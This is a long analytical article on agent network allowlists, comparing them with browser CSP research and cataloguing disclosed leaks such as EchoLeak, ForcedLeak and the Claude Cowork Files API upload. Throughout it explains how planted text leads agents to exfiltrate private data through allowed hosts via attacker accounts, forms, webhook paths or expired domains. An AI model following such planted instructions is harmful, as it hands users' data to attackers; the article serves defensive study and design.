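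The scanner requests one page from each domain and examines the response headers, where most websites put their CSP. Every header and rule starts with 100 points and loses some for each problem, and the worst problem sets the score. A missing required protection scores zero. CentralCSP then combines the scores, giving more weight to the protections it considers most important. The results cover whichever domains CentralCSP happens to scan and aren't weighted by traffic, so a rarely visited site counts as much as a popular one. The scanner also misses policies that a site sends only to logged-in users.

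The pass marks are high. Only 83 domains pass the test for resistance to script injection, which requires several newer protections on top of a strict CSP. CentralCSP's more general assessment of CSP gives a pass to 5,049 sites, or 4.4% of those it assessed. Neither figure is comparable with the 2016 study's result, that the program could find no weakness in about 5% of policies.

The test most relevant to agents checks for protection against exfiltration. CSP can restrict where a page sends data as well as where it gets scripts, with separate rules for background requests, images and form destinations. A domain passes if it limits all three to known hosts. Only 97 of the 521,442 domains pass. Another 7,324 have partial protection, and the remaining 98.6% count as exposed. Nearly four fifths of the domains fail because they have no CSP, but even among the 118,078 that have one, fewer than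 one in a thousand passes.

The average score on this test is 45 out of 100, which suggests much better protection than the 97 passes do. CentralCSP warns that the average includes partial credit. A site can score well for limiting images while leaving background requests open, so data can still get out.

The 97 successes don't show that host lists keep data in, either, because an allowed host can still deliver data to a stranger's account. CentralCSP advises site owners to restrict background requests to the site itself and "your API/analytics hosts", but analytics hosts are a well-documented route for leaking data.

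### Google Analytics as a way out

Google Analytics counts visits to websites. All customers' pages send information about each visit to the same Google host, along with an identifier for the account that should receive it.

HUMAN Security's *Exfiltrating User’s Private Data Using Google Analytics to Bypass CSP* (June 2020) showed how an attacker could use this arrangement to steal passwords. The demonstration used Twitter's login page, whose CSP allowed Google Analytics. A malicious script on the page could send the username and password to Google, disguised as visit data and labeled with the attacker's account identifier. The attacker could then read them in an ordinary Analytics report. CSP couldn't block the attacker's account while allowing Twitter's, because it doesn't check the query part of an address, which contains the identifier.

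This is account substitution, as in the later uploads from Claude, but the attacker doesn't need a secret key because an Analytics identifier only names the account.

The company also counted how many sites might be affected. Of the three million most popular domains, about 210,000 used CSP, and 17,000 of those allowed Google Analytics, more than allowed any other domain. The demonstration covered a single page, so nobody knows how many of the 17,000 would have let data out this way. As a remedy, HUMAN Security suggested that services put the customer's identifier in the path or the subdomain, where a CSP can check it. An entry for Harbour's own S3 bucket works on the same principle.

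### What carries over to agents

Script rules control the code coming into a page, while an agent's allowlist controls the data going out, so an attacker wants different things from a listed host in each case.

| | Script rule in a CSP | Egress allowlist for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the list is meant to stop | An attacker's code reaching the page | Private data reaching an attacker |
| What makes a listed host unsafe | The attacker can influence its replies, or it has a library that runs page text as code | The attacker can read something that other people send to it |
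| Typical example | A JSONP endpoint | File storage with open sign-up |
| What the attacker needs first | A cross-site scripting flaw in the website | Planted text that the agent follows |

None of these percentages carry over to agent allowlists, because a host can be safe to load scripts from but unsafe to send data to, or the reverse. The 2016 study found that attackers could use Google Analytics to bypass a script rule only if the policy also allowed text to be run as code. Data can be sent out through Google Analytics without that condition. Allowing a server that only hands out copies of AngularJS can let an attacker bypass a script rule, but a misled agent can't leak a document through that server unless the attacker can see its logs or download counts. The share of agent allowlists with an unsafe host could therefore be higher or lower than 41.65%.

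Agent allowlists also differ from browser policies in who writes them. Thousands of web developers wrote the policies in the 2016 study, each for one site or application. Many agents use a default list that a vendor wrote for all its customers, so one unsafe entry in a popular default list may affect more users than hundreds of mistakes in separate policies.

The reasoning carries over much better. In both cases, the person writing the list assumes that no listed host offers anything an attacker can use, and a single exception defeats the list. CentralCSP's *How JSONP endpoints bypass your CSP* calls a host-based policy "only as strong as the weakest endpoint on every host you list", and the same is true of Harbour's list.

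As with browser allowlists, host operators lack a motive to make agent allowlists safer, so GitHub and Google are unlikely to remove public pages or forms for that purpose. The hosts that people most need to list are also likely to have many features, and each one gives an attacker another opportunity.

Any future count of agent allowlists should separate agents with unrestricted access from agents whose lists contain an unsafe host, just as the strict policies in the 2016 figures had to be separated from those that allowed inline scripts. The count would probably be a lower bound, because a program can search only for routes that somebody has already discovered. For example, few people would have counted Bing's tracking links as a way to send out data before Tenable published its work on ChatGPT.

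### The lack of a study on agent allowlists

No published study appears to have measured how many agent allowlists in use contain a host that could pass data to an attacker. There is little research on this part of agent security in general. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, sorts the research on coding agents into categories and has only one paper under network egress control.

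Several papers still recommend host lists, relying on the assumption that the browser studies undermined. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that if an agent copies customer records from another site into Salesforce, limiting it to those two domains prevents exfiltration to third-party servers, whatever instructions it encounters. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) calls network policy "the most direct way" to prevent exfiltration, and its list of allowed outside hosts typically contains only the model provider's address. But the uploads from Claude and Cowork needed access to only one such host, api.anthropic.com.

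*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, includes its allowlists. Its operations agents may contact api.anthropic.com, hooks.slack.com and api.telegram.org. According to the paper, this keeps them from reaching arbitrary webhooks, which are addresses that accept messages from other programs, but hooks.slack.com hosts webhooks for Slack's customers, and the request's path determines which workspace gets the message. Telegram lets anyone create a bot, and the request's path contains the bot's token. An attacker could supply a Slack path or a bot token in planted text. The design keeps the agents' own keys out of their reach, but like Claude Code's placeholder credentials, that doesn't stop them from using the attacker's path or token.

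*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a November paper about testing coding agents fairly, is more careful and states that allowing a domain gives access to the whole service. Its system handles the model provider separately, through a relay that adds the provider's key itself and by default forwards only text-generation requests. This blocks the provider's file storage and tools such as web search, which run on the provider's servers and would bypass the proxy. Other allowed domains don't have this protection.

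Two recent papers come close to the missing measurement. *Silent Egress* (2026) records agents' network traffic to find leaks that their written answers don't reveal, but it doesn't examine which hosts companies allow. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents behind a proxy with a fixed allowlist of 205 domains, which it prints in full. It doesn't assess whether the entries are safe, though they include ghcr.io, where any GitHub user can publish software images.

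Researchers could start with a published list like that one and check each host for open sign-up, public posting and server-side fetch, much as the 2016 study checked hosts for JSONP. Finding out which allowlists companies actually use would be harder, because an agent's allowlist, unlike a CSP, is stored in private settings. Public code has offered little help so far. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) analysed 10,008 public repositories containing agent configuration files and could confirm only 31 permission declarations of any kind.

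## How lists grow and go out of date

The Internet Archive has saved many websites' CSP headers over the years. These records show allowlists getting longer and becoming too much work to maintain, and some sites eventually replace them with a rule that allows everything. The same pressures apply to agents' allowlists.

### Why adding a host is easier than removing one

Suppose Harbour's agent tries to install a software component and the proxy refuses the connection. The task fails, somebody notices, and adding the host fixes the problem in a minute. Removing a host has no such visible benefit, because nobody sees a theft that was prevented. If no task needs the entry any more, nobody notices the removal. If a monthly report still depends on it, the report breaks and whoever removed the entry gets the complaint.

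Agent products tend to reinforce this imbalance. GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) explains that when the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request, the code change it submits for review. Without the warning, the developer would have to guess why the task failed. But Copilot doesn't warn about an entry that no task has used for a year. The same announcement introduced settings for adding hosts and for turning the firewall off.

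OpenAI tells Codex users that finding the right domains may take "trial and error", and promises to update its preset list based on feedback. That feedback probably comes mostly from people whose tasks failed, since users have no reason to report an unnecessary entry. In Claude Science, Anthropic lets users add domains one at a time or paste in a whole list.

Hosts can also be harder to remove across an organisation when each environment has its own list of domains, as in Claude Code's cloud sessions. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, administrators cannot push one allowlist to every member's environments. They can edit the environments they have shared, but a host that a member added to a personal environment stays there until the member deletes it.

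### What happened to browser lists

Roth and colleagues collected the CSP headers of 10,000 popular websites from daily Internet Archive snapshots between 2012 and the end of 2018. The median list of script sources hardly grew, but the longest lists did, some to more than 200 sources. List length can also understate how much a site allows, because a single entry can allow every HTTPS host. From 2017, the listed hosts were also less popular on average than before. The researchers considered this a bad sign, because popular sites tend to have better security.

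At the end of the study, roughly 10% of sites with a CSP still changed it at least once a month. The average number of changes had fallen over the years, but mainly because more sites were using CSP for simpler jobs that don't require a list of hosts, such as enforcing encrypted connections.

Airbnb's policy shows how this can go. Its first version was in report-only mode, in which browsers report violations but don't block anything.

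| Date | Where scripts could come from | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2014 | 17 sites | Report only |
| 27 March 2015 | 21 sites | Report only |
| 28 March 2015 | Any HTTPS host | Report only |
| 22 May 2015 | Any HTTPS host | Enforced |
| 13 January 2018 | A limited list | Enforced |
| 16 January 2018 | Any HTTPS host | Enforced |
| 13 March 2018 | A limited list, with 33 sites in its final form | Enforced |

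Airbnb took more than three years to get from its first list to one it could keep in force. Between May 2015 and December 2017, it changed the policy 222 times. Those changes only added and removed fingerprints of approved inline scripts, while scripts from any HTTPS host, including an attacker's, could still run.

An agent's list can end the same way. Docker documents a single wildcard rule that allows all outgoing traffic, and says its advantage is that agents can install packages and call any outside service "without additional configuration". The rule would be tempting to add after a week of blocked tasks.

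The researchers also tried to work out why Airbnb's list of sites kept changing. They could trace only 10 of 106 changes to something new on the start page. They explained another 15 by following the page's links, which took more than 106,000 requests to the Internet Archive. Airbnb's own developers presumably knew more, but anyone who inherits a long list has a similar difficulty, because a bare hostname doesn't show which task needed it or whether that task still exists.

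By December 2018, 79 sites that had used CSP for at least a year had stopped using it. Roth and colleagues examined 63 sites that had enforced content restrictions for at least a month and then dropped them. On 25 of these, the policy had kept gaining entries for other companies' hosts, and the researchers think that keeping up with them had probably become too burdensome.

Lists can also shrink. GitHub's script list had five entries in November 2013 and eventually just one, because GitHub stopped using Google Analytics and moved all its scripts to its own host. A company could similarly shorten its agents' list by keeping copies of the software components they need on its own server and listing that server instead of the public stores. Pinterest's list, however, grew from 15 sites to 23 by May 2017, when Pinterest adopted nonces, which let modern browsers ignore the list. The list kept growing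 afterward because older browsers still relied on it.

### Approval prompts and warning fatigue

Some agents, including Claude Code, ask the user to approve additions to their lists. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and it reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. People gave each prompt less attention as they saw more of them.

The 93% figure covers every kind of prompt, including requests to edit files and run commands, and most of those approvals may have been correct. It doesn't measure how often people approve unsafe hosts. If users approved network prompts at the same rate without looking at the names, 93 of every 100 unsafe hosts would get through. Some users do look and would refuse a strange name, but this gives limited protection against the hosts that matter here, because users are likely to approve a name they recognise,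 such as docs.google.com.

Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code, where commands can write to the project folder without asking, reduced permission prompts by 84%. Fewer prompts may help people take the remaining ones seriously. Anthropic's usage data suggests that attention also shifts with experience. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works when an agent is visibly going off course, but it works less well for an upload that takes a second and goes to a host already on the list.

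OpenAI had the same worry when it decided how ChatGPT should check links. It chose not to rely on a list of trusted sites partly because overly strict rules cause frequent warnings and false alarms, which "can train people to click through prompts without thinking". A short list produces more prompts, and people who have stopped reading them will soon make the list longer by approving new sites.

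### How risk compounds with length

In the 2016 study of browser policies, Weichselbaum and colleagues found a median of 12 listed hosts per policy and a maximum of 512. Very short lists were quite safe, but the researchers could bypass 94.8% of the policies that listed 12 hosts.

A simple model shows how a list can become so unsafe when most of its hosts are fine. Suppose that each host is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a list of n hosts contains at least one unsafe host is then:

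**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Setting this equal to 0.948 for n = 12 gives p ≈ 0.22. At that rate, a list of 5 hosts would be unsafe 71% of the time and a list of 30 hosts 99.9% of the time, even though almost four out of five hosts are safe.

The value of 0.22 is probably too high, because the 94.8% seems to include policies that failed for other reasons, mainly because they allowed inline scripts. Two other results from the study count only policies with an unsafe host, which were 75.81% of all policies and 41.65% of the strict ones. These results cover lists of every length, but treating 12 hosts as typical gives a rough idea of how much the value depends on the percentage used to calculate it.

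| Share of 12-host lists that are unsafe | Implied p | 5 hosts | 30 hosts | 200 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94.8% | 22% | 71% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 75.81% | 11% | 45% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 41.65% | 4.4% | 20% | 74% | Over 99.9% |

The assumption of independence is false. Websites tend to list the same few popular hosts, which is why ten hosts were enough to defeat 68% of the policies. Developers also differ in how carefully they choose hosts, so some lists fail while they are still short and others can grow for a long time without failing. If developers differ greatly in care, and the model is still fitted to the same result at 12 hosts, the true share of unsafe lists would be higher than the table shows at 5 hosts and lower at 30.

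Adding a host to a list L can enlarge the group of people an agent could reach but can never shrink it, whether or not the hosts are independent. That group is the union of R(h) over every host h in L, where R(h) is the set of people the agent could reach through h. Under the model, which assumes independence, a list of 200 hosts has at least a 50% chance of being entirely safe only if no more than about one host in 290 is unsafe.

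### The lists that agents start with

Several vendors supply default lists in that range. Counting each published name or address once gives these totals:

| Product and list | Entries |
|---|---|
| Claude chat product, "Package managers only" | 16 |
| Codex in the cloud, "Common dependencies" | 71 |
| Claude Code cloud sessions, earlier version | 189 |
| Claude Code cloud sessions, mid-2026 version | 202 |
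| GitHub Copilot cloud agent, recommended list | 216 |

The longer lists include hosts already known to accept data for strangers, so judging them doesn't require a probability model. Their length mostly makes them harder to repair. An administrator who replaced `*.amazonaws.com` in the Claude Code list with the company's own storage bucket would still have to deal with `*.googleapis.com`, which covers Google's cloud storage, and then with gitlab.com, bitbucket.org and sourceforge.net.

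The earlier Claude Code list comes from Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*, which survives in a copy on another website. The mid-2026 version has 13 more entries. Anthropic removed only two names, both apparent mistakes, and replaced them with the correct ones. The additions include api.honeycomb.io and another address for Datadog. Both companies sell monitoring services that collect data from their customers' software, so an attacker with an account at either could probably receive data from a misled agent. Anthropic also added fonts.googleapis.com, although `*.googleapis.com` already covered it. Redundant entries like this are harmless in themselves, but they suggest that people add to the list without rereading it.

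A user who writes a custom list for these sessions can tick a box to "Also include default list of common package managers". Ticking it adds the whole default list, including the monitoring services and the wildcards for Amazon's and Google's clouds. A user who wants only the package managers has to copy those entries by hand.

GitHub's list is the longest of the group but in places the most precise. The *Copilot allowlist reference* lists twenty storage accounts on Microsoft's Azure cloud, from productionresultssa0 to productionresultssa19. A single wildcard could have replaced all twenty, but it would also have allowed every other Azure storage customer's accounts. For Google's cloud storage, GitHub lists particular paths, such as the one that holds packages for the Dart programming language. The number of entries is therefore a poor way to compare products. It is more useful for comparing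 versions of one vendor's list, provided the style of the entries hasn't changed.

The lists also overlap heavily. Of the 71 entries in OpenAI's preset, 59 appear word for word in Anthropic's mid-2026 list. Kiro has a preset with the same name as OpenAI's and many of the same domains. The vendors serve the same developers, so some overlap is natural, and they may also have borrowed from one another. Either way, their failures aren't independent. A new way to pass data through sourceforge.net, for example, could threaten users of both Codex and Claude Code.

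In some products, a list can grow without its owner seeing any hostnames. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents as part of a project's automation, lets a developer write a word such as `python` to allow a bundle of hosts. An earlier version of GitHub's *Network Permissions* listed bundles for twelve programming languages, and GitHub later added a thirteenth, for Julia. These bundles are convenient and avoid spelling mistakes, but a developer who reviews the file sees one word and has to look up which hosts it currently allows.

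Anthropic's Managed Agents went further, with the six extra hosts that Pluto Security found in April 2026. The evidence for them is fairly strong. Programs in the sandbox identify themselves to the proxy with a signed token, which the researchers decoded to read the list of hosts inside. Besides Anthropic's main API and outside services, the list included a test version of the API and an internal store of software. The proxy checks the token on every request, and it refused hosts that weren't listed. But the researchers don't describe sending a request to each of the six extra hosts, and Anthropic may have changed the product since, as it was then in public beta.

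Built-in exceptions are common, and vendors often disclose them. GitHub states that Copilot's firewall always allows the hosts Copilot uses to work with GitHub. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the connection to Anthropic's API works even when the user sets network access to "None", and Anthropic's earlier documentation warned that data might leave that way. With Managed Agents, a customer could review the configuration carefully and still miss six of the seven allowed hosts. An attacker might find the hosts the customer missed, because any program in the sandbox could read the token to find out which hosts were open.

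### How a list becomes unsafe without changing

Harbour's condition for each host, R(h) ⊆ T, describes a single moment. To include time, let Rₜ(h) be everyone a request to host h could reach on date t. If Harbour checks a host on the day it adds the entry, it knows that R₀(h) ⊆ T. The host can later change so that the condition fails, even if nobody at Harbour edits the list.

The most common reason is probably that a host adds a new feature. Anthropic's API generated text before it offered file storage. A company that had allowed api.anthropic.com before then would have gained the upload route that Rehberger later demonstrated, without doing anything. Similarly, Harbour's payroll supplier could start letting customers share documents through public links. The supplier would probably announce this as an improvement, and the person at Harbour who read the announcement might not know that the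 change affected an agent's allowlist.

Anthropic's engineers note that if a company installs an agent's tool on its own computers, it can inspect the tool and keep the same version for as long as it likes. But a tool that runs on somebody else's server "can change behavior at any point after you've approved it". The same is true of every outside host on an allowlist, since Harbour can't keep using last year's version of a storage service.

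Mistakes also persist. Roth and colleagues found that 50 of 373 sites trusted a domain an attacker could have abused, and eleven of those 50 had apparently misspelled a name. Experian, the credit-reporting company, had optmster.com on its list for seven months. Unlike a mistyped address in a browser, which affects one visit, a misspelled allowlist entry lasts until someone corrects it. Even after someone notices that the intended host is blocked and adds the right name, the wrong one can stay on the list because it no longer causes any trouble.

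Vendors make such mistakes too. The earlier version of Anthropic's list included kotlin.org and www.kotlin.org among the sources for Java and related languages. The mid-2026 version instead has kotlinlang.org and www.kotlinlang.org, the website of the Kotlin programming language. Until Anthropic corrected this, every session that used the default list could send data to whoever owned kotlin.org, though nothing suggests that the owner took advantage of it. A misspelling on Experian's list affected one company's website, but this one affected every customer who kept the default. Anthropic could also fix it for all of them with a single correction.

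Domains can also expire, and anyone can then register them. Roth and colleagues found 16 unregistered domains on the lists of 15 sites. Nine had expired after the sites listed them, and the other seven were unregistered the whole time they were listed. The restaurant site Zomato had an unregistered domain on its list for 39 days. If an agent's list contains an expired domain, an attacker can buy it and receive data directly, without an account on somebody else's service. OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub still list addresses at RubyForge and JCenter, two software stores that stopped accepting new packages years ago. Neither domain appears to be for sale, but the entries are safe only as long as the owners keep renewing names they have little use for.

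The largest group in the study, 26 sites, had listed names that resolved to private network addresses. An attacker on the same office or café network as a visitor could have answered at such an address and supplied a malicious script. Dropbox had this problem with marketo.net for three months. The problem matters less for an agent whose proxy rejects names that resolve only to local addresses, as Claude Code's does.

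Anthropic's earlier documentation advised users to review their allowed domains periodically. A review should catch misspellings and abandoned names fairly quickly, because a reviewer can look up who owns each domain. Finding new features takes longer, because the reviewer has to learn what each service now offers, who can open an account, and whether the service fetches addresses for its users. Even then, the reviewer could easily miss something like the Teams preview service in EchoLeak, which took security researchers some effort to find. If checking one host took 15 minutes, Harbour could review a list of five in an hour and a quarter, but reviewing the 202 entries in Claude Code's default list would take more than 50 hours each time.

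## Why vendors keep finding the same flaw

A list of 202 hosts is hard to review, but Claude's chat product leaked data even with a short list that began with Anthropic's own address. Other vendors have had similar leaks through hosts they run or know well. Between September 2023 and October 2026, researchers disclosed at least twelve leaks in which the host check worked correctly and private data still got out.

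### The record since 2023

Each date is when the vendor received the report, unless the table gives the date of publication.

| Date | Product | Allowed host | What the attacker controlled | Vendor's response | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Google Bard | script.google.com, under `*.google.com` | An Apps Script program | Confirmed a fix | One month |
| December 2024 | ChatGPT | bing.com | Pages in Bing's index | Left six requests for an update without a fix | More than three months |
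| January 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | `*.teams.microsoft.com` | A server that Teams contacted for images | Fixed it on Microsoft's servers | Four months |
| June 2025 | GitHub Copilot Chat (CamoLeak) | camo.githubusercontent.com | The images behind a set of signed addresses | Removed images from answers | Two months |
| September 2025 (published) | Salesforce Agentforce (ForcedLeak) | `*.my-salesforce-cms.com` | The domain itself, which had expired | Corrected the list and restricted links | Fixed by publication |
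| October 2025 | Claude chat product | api.anthropic.com | An Anthropic account | Closed the report, then accepted it | Still open after seven months |
| November 2025 (published) | Google Antigravity | webhook.site | A log of incoming requests | Called such leaks a known issue | Unknown |
| December 2025 | Superhuman | docs.google.com | A Google Form | Disabled the affected features | Three days |
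| January 2026 | Claude Cowork | api.anthropic.com | An Anthropic account | Added a proxy that accepts one token | Under five months |
| April 2026 | OpenAI Codex | docs.google.com | A Google Form | Fixed it | Unknown |
| 2026 | Claude Code's page-fetching tool | huggingface.co | Repositories with public download counts | Fixed it in a new version | Unknown |
| October 2026 (published) | Vercel Sandbox | A server the customer had approved | A second server, which the approved one contacted | Asked for time to find a patch | Open at publication |

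The true number of leaks is probably higher, because vendors may have fixed others without telling anyone. The vendor wrote the allowlist in nearly every case, so customer carelessness doesn't explain the leaks.

ForcedLeak is the clearest example of an allowlist entry that became unsafe. Willison describes how Noma Security planted text through a Salesforce web form that lets strangers register as sales leads. When an employee asked the Agentforce assistant about the new lead, its answer included an image whose URL contained other leads' email addresses. Salesforce's CSP allowed images from a domain that had expired, so the researchers registered the domain and read the email addresses in their server's log.

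Vercel Sandbox is harder to classify. AIR, the startup that found the leak, blames a flaw in the network filter, which would mean the host check was broken. But as Smalley describes the demonstration, the agent sends a specially made digital certificate to an approved server, which then contacts the attacker's server. The sandbox itself connects only to the approved server, so even a perfect host check would let the data through.

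Three other disclosures from 2026 don't fit this pattern. *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access* (Coker, 2026) reports that Tenet Security hijacked agents by planting fake reports in the logs they read. The attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code in a setup that Cloudflare recommends, but the article describes no host check that stolen data had to pass. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork leaked data through emails that could load images from outside websites, and no allowlist restricted those websites. A July attack on the page-fetching tool in Claude's chat product got around a rule that applied to complete addresses rather than hosts.

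Two of the three quickest repairs on record removed a feature from the product. Superhuman switched off features over a weekend, and GitHub stopped displaying images in Copilot Chat within two months. Google fixed Bard in a month, and Bard kept displaying images. Anthropic kept its own host on Cowork's allowlist and had to build a finer check, which took longer. There are too few dated cases to draw a firm conclusion.

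### Hosts that belong to the vendor

If a product needs its vendor's servers to run, the vendor's host goes on the allowlist before anyone considers what else that host can do. Anthropic has documented this for Cowork, whose first version ran the entire agent inside a virtual machine. GitHub also keeps its own hosts open to Copilot's agent, regardless of the customer's firewall settings.

Six of the twelve leaks went through a domain that the vendor owned or had apparently once owned, but most of those products didn't need the function that leaked the data. Bard had to display Google's images, which doesn't require Apps Script, and Salesforce had no use for an expired domain. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes the chat product's sandbox as a temporary container for running code. Claude could probably answer its users without that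 container ever contacting Anthropic's API.

These cases are better explained by vendors assuming that their own domains are safe and allowlisting them broadly. This is an inference, but the wildcards in Google's and Microsoft's image lists support it.

The other leaks need a different explanation, because OpenAI doesn't run docs.google.com and Google doesn't run webhook.site. People keep documents on docs.google.com and download models from huggingface.co, which would have justified allowing those two hosts, and whoever listed them may have thought only of those uses.

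### Tests that the flaw passes

A natural way to test an allowlist is to try an unlisted host and expect a refusal, then try a listed one and expect a connection. The upload from Cowork would pass this test because it connects to api.anthropic.com, which is on the list. Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, told Smalley much the same about Vercel: "from the sandbox perspective, everything looked fine."

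In the notation used earlier, the tester picks a request q with h(q) ∉ L and confirms that the proxy blocks it. To find the flaw, the tester would have to look for a request with

**h(q) ∈ L and W(q) ⊄ T**

which means a request to a listed host that somebody untrusted can read. Any unlisted host will do for the ordinary test. The search for a leak requires the tester to know what each listed service can do and who can have an account there.

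The work of testing an allowlist entry depends on the kind of leak. For account substitution, a tester could open a second account with the listed service, upload a file from the sandbox using that account's key, and check whether the file arrives. That might take an afternoon. Security researchers took much longer to find the Teams preview service behind EchoLeak, and few vendors would budget for such a search on every entry.

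Vendors rarely publish their internal tests, so outsiders cannot confirm that this is how they missed the flaw. It plausibly explains a first occurrence, but it explains Cowork less well, because Rehberger had published a suitable test case before Anthropic released the product. MintMCP's *Claude Cowork File Exfiltration Vulnerability* (2026) dates the release to 12 January 2026, more than two months after Rehberger described the upload route.

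### Reports that fall between safety and security

Rehberger sent Anthropic his report on the Files API on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a service that companies use to receive reports of security flaws. Anthropic closed it an hour later. According to Embrace The Red, Anthropic replied that the issue was "explicitly out of scope" and that it considered it a model safety issue. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that data exfiltration flaws of this kind were in scope and that it should not have closed the report, which it attributed to a problem in its process.

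The mistake is understandable because the leak begins when a model follows instructions it should have ignored, and reports about a model's behaviour usually go to people who work on models. They can train Claude to be more suspicious, but they probably can't change the allowlist. Rehberger objected that safety is about accidents, whereas this was a security problem because the default network setting had given an adversary a way to take data.

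Anthropic's own statements document the misclassification, but it probably delayed the repair by less than a week. Anthropic corrected the classification within five days, and seven months later the upload route in the chat product was still on the list of issues to fix.

Other vendors have also struggled to decide what kind of problem these leaks are. After weeks of questions about data leaks in its Grok chatbot, xAI closed all of Rehberger's reports as "Informational". Slack answered a 2024 report from PromptArmor by saying that its AI was meant to search public channels, which didn't address the risk that text planted in such a channel could expose a private key. Google told a researcher that a leak through images in Antigravity was intended behaviour. Willison collected all three responses. None of these leaks depended on an allowed host, so vendors have trouble classifying leaks that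 don't involve allowlists too.

It isn't universal either. Superhuman treated its leak as urgent, and Salesforce audited its allowlist and then added a new control on links. OpenAI had no bug bounty for such reports in early 2023, when Rehberger first wrote to it about leaks through images in ChatGPT. According to Embrace The Red, he had to use email and found little interest in a fix.

### Repairs that stay with one product

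Anthropic's handling of the Files API is the best-documented case of a vendor not applying what it learned from one product to another. The company accepted Rehberger's report about the chat product on 30 October 2025, then released Cowork 74 days later with the same host allowed. By late May 2026 it had fixed Cowork but not the chat product.

Microsoft's history is similar over a longer period. In 2023 Rehberger also reported the image leak in Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. Microsoft fixed it that May with a CSP that generally stopped the chatbot from loading images. Almost two years later, in January 2025, researchers found EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot had a CSP too, but its list of permitted hosts was broad enough to allow the attack.

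A fix can miss part of a product. OpenAI introduced its url_safe check in December 2023 but left it out of ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps. A year later, Anthropic fixed an image leak in Claude's iPhone app, and Rehberger said that mobile apps often have this problem too.

The flaw may recur partly because a vendor's own developers don't always use its fix. OpenAI's newer link check compares links with an index of public addresses, and Rehberger considers it a significant improvement. But he warns in Embrace The Red that some developers at OpenAI may not know it exists or may not use it, a problem he has often met in his own security work. His warning is based on that experience, not on evidence about OpenAI's teams.

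Products that run code differently can also need separate repairs, even if both teams know about the flaw. Cowork's proxy recognises the token that belongs to one virtual machine. The chat product runs code in a different kind of sandbox on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic would have to decide again where to put the check and what it should accept.

Lessons spread even less reliably between companies. PromptArmor had published its account of the Superhuman leak by mid-January 2026, and in April it found the same route through Google Forms in Codex. Willison (2026) complains that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation, and praises Anthropic's account of its own designs as an exception. Better documentation would help vendors learn from a competitor's fix, but poor documentation can't be the main obstacle, because researchers had been describing the leaks themselves in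 detail since 2023.

### Advice that stops at the hostname

Most guidance for engineers on agent networks is about hosts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists network limits as one of three mandatory controls. It states that blocking arbitrary sites "prevents exfiltration of data" unless the attacker has a further exploit. It recommends a tightly scoped allowlist, enforced by an HTTP proxy or by rules on network addresses and ports. NVIDIA also advises companies to keep secrets away from the agent, which limits what an attacker can steal. The guidance does not cover requests that carry the attacker's own key to an allowed host.

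*Containing the Autonomous Operator*, an October 2026 design for agents on Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines), comes closer to describing the problem. It assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. Its sample policy allows one outside host, Amazon's service for running AI models. The paper acknowledges that this host must stay open "by necessity" and lists it among the remaining ways for data to leak.

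However, the paper considers only the model provider as a recipient there, and its remedies are contracts, rules about where data may be stored, and keeping sensitive data out of the model's input. It doesn't discuss data reaching a stranger with an account at the same provider. A passage on Google's cloud mentions a control that limits where data can go "even with valid credentials", but the core design doesn't require such a control.

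The same paper requires a gateway to check the details of each tool call as well as the tool's name. For instance, an agent may have good reason to change how many copies of a service are running, but setting the number to zero shuts the service down. The same reasoning applies to network requests, where the host is like the tool's name and the key and path are like the call's details, but the sample network policy checks only the host.

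That policy also lets the agent look up any name in DNS. An agent can write data into the name it looks up, and the query may then reach a server run by the domain's owner. NVIDIA therefore recommends restricting agents to trusted DNS servers, but a trusted server that forwards every query would still pass the data on.

Vendors keep adding host-level settings too. PromptArmor's log of changes to Cowork has an entry for 29 May 2026 that records a new allowlist for the hosts the agent may fetch while it processes search results. Anthropic had published its warning about domain lists four days earlier. The setting is still worth having because it can block servers an attacker owns outright.

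After the Ghostjacking research, Tenet advised companies to deny outbound access by default, and Coker repeats the claim that this alone stops the data leak. That is true of an agent with no network access, but the agents in the study worked with Datadog and Sentry, which collect data from their customers' software. A company that followed the advice might soon add exceptions for both.

### What web developers said about their lists

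Nobody appears to have interviewed the people who write allowlists for agents, but for *12 Angry Developers*, Roth, Gröber and colleagues (2021) interviewed twelve web developers who had experience with CSP. Each developer then spent 45 minutes writing a policy for a small note-taking website that loaded two popular code libraries from other companies' hosts.

Ten of the twelve allowed the other company's whole domain, and one allowed only the full address of the file. None used a nonce for these scripts, though the researchers call nonces the easiest and most secure solution. The 2016 study had shown five years earlier how easily attackers could get around lists of hosts.

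Roth and colleagues trace the choice mainly to the developers' sources. The guides that participants consulted used whole domains in their main examples, and a highly ranked one presented nonces only as a way to approve inline scripts. Four participants started from a policy that a tool had generated, and those tools also proposed domains or full addresses. Engineers who set up an agent with NVIDIA's guidance or the Kubernetes design could also easily copy the form of rule they are shown.

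The interviews also support the explanation about tests. Four developers said that a security test or a consultant had prompted them to adopt CSP, and the researchers observe that it can become a formality. Some online scanners check only whether a website has a policy, not whether an attacker could bypass it. Similarly, a company that asks its agent vendor only whether there is an allowlist doesn't find out whether an attacker could get around it.

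Ten participants also gave lack of time or money as a reason for weak policies, and half admitted that security is often a secondary goal in web development. Three said that companies usually care more about keeping a site working than about securing it. Four complained about the upkeep, since each new feature may need another entry in the policy.

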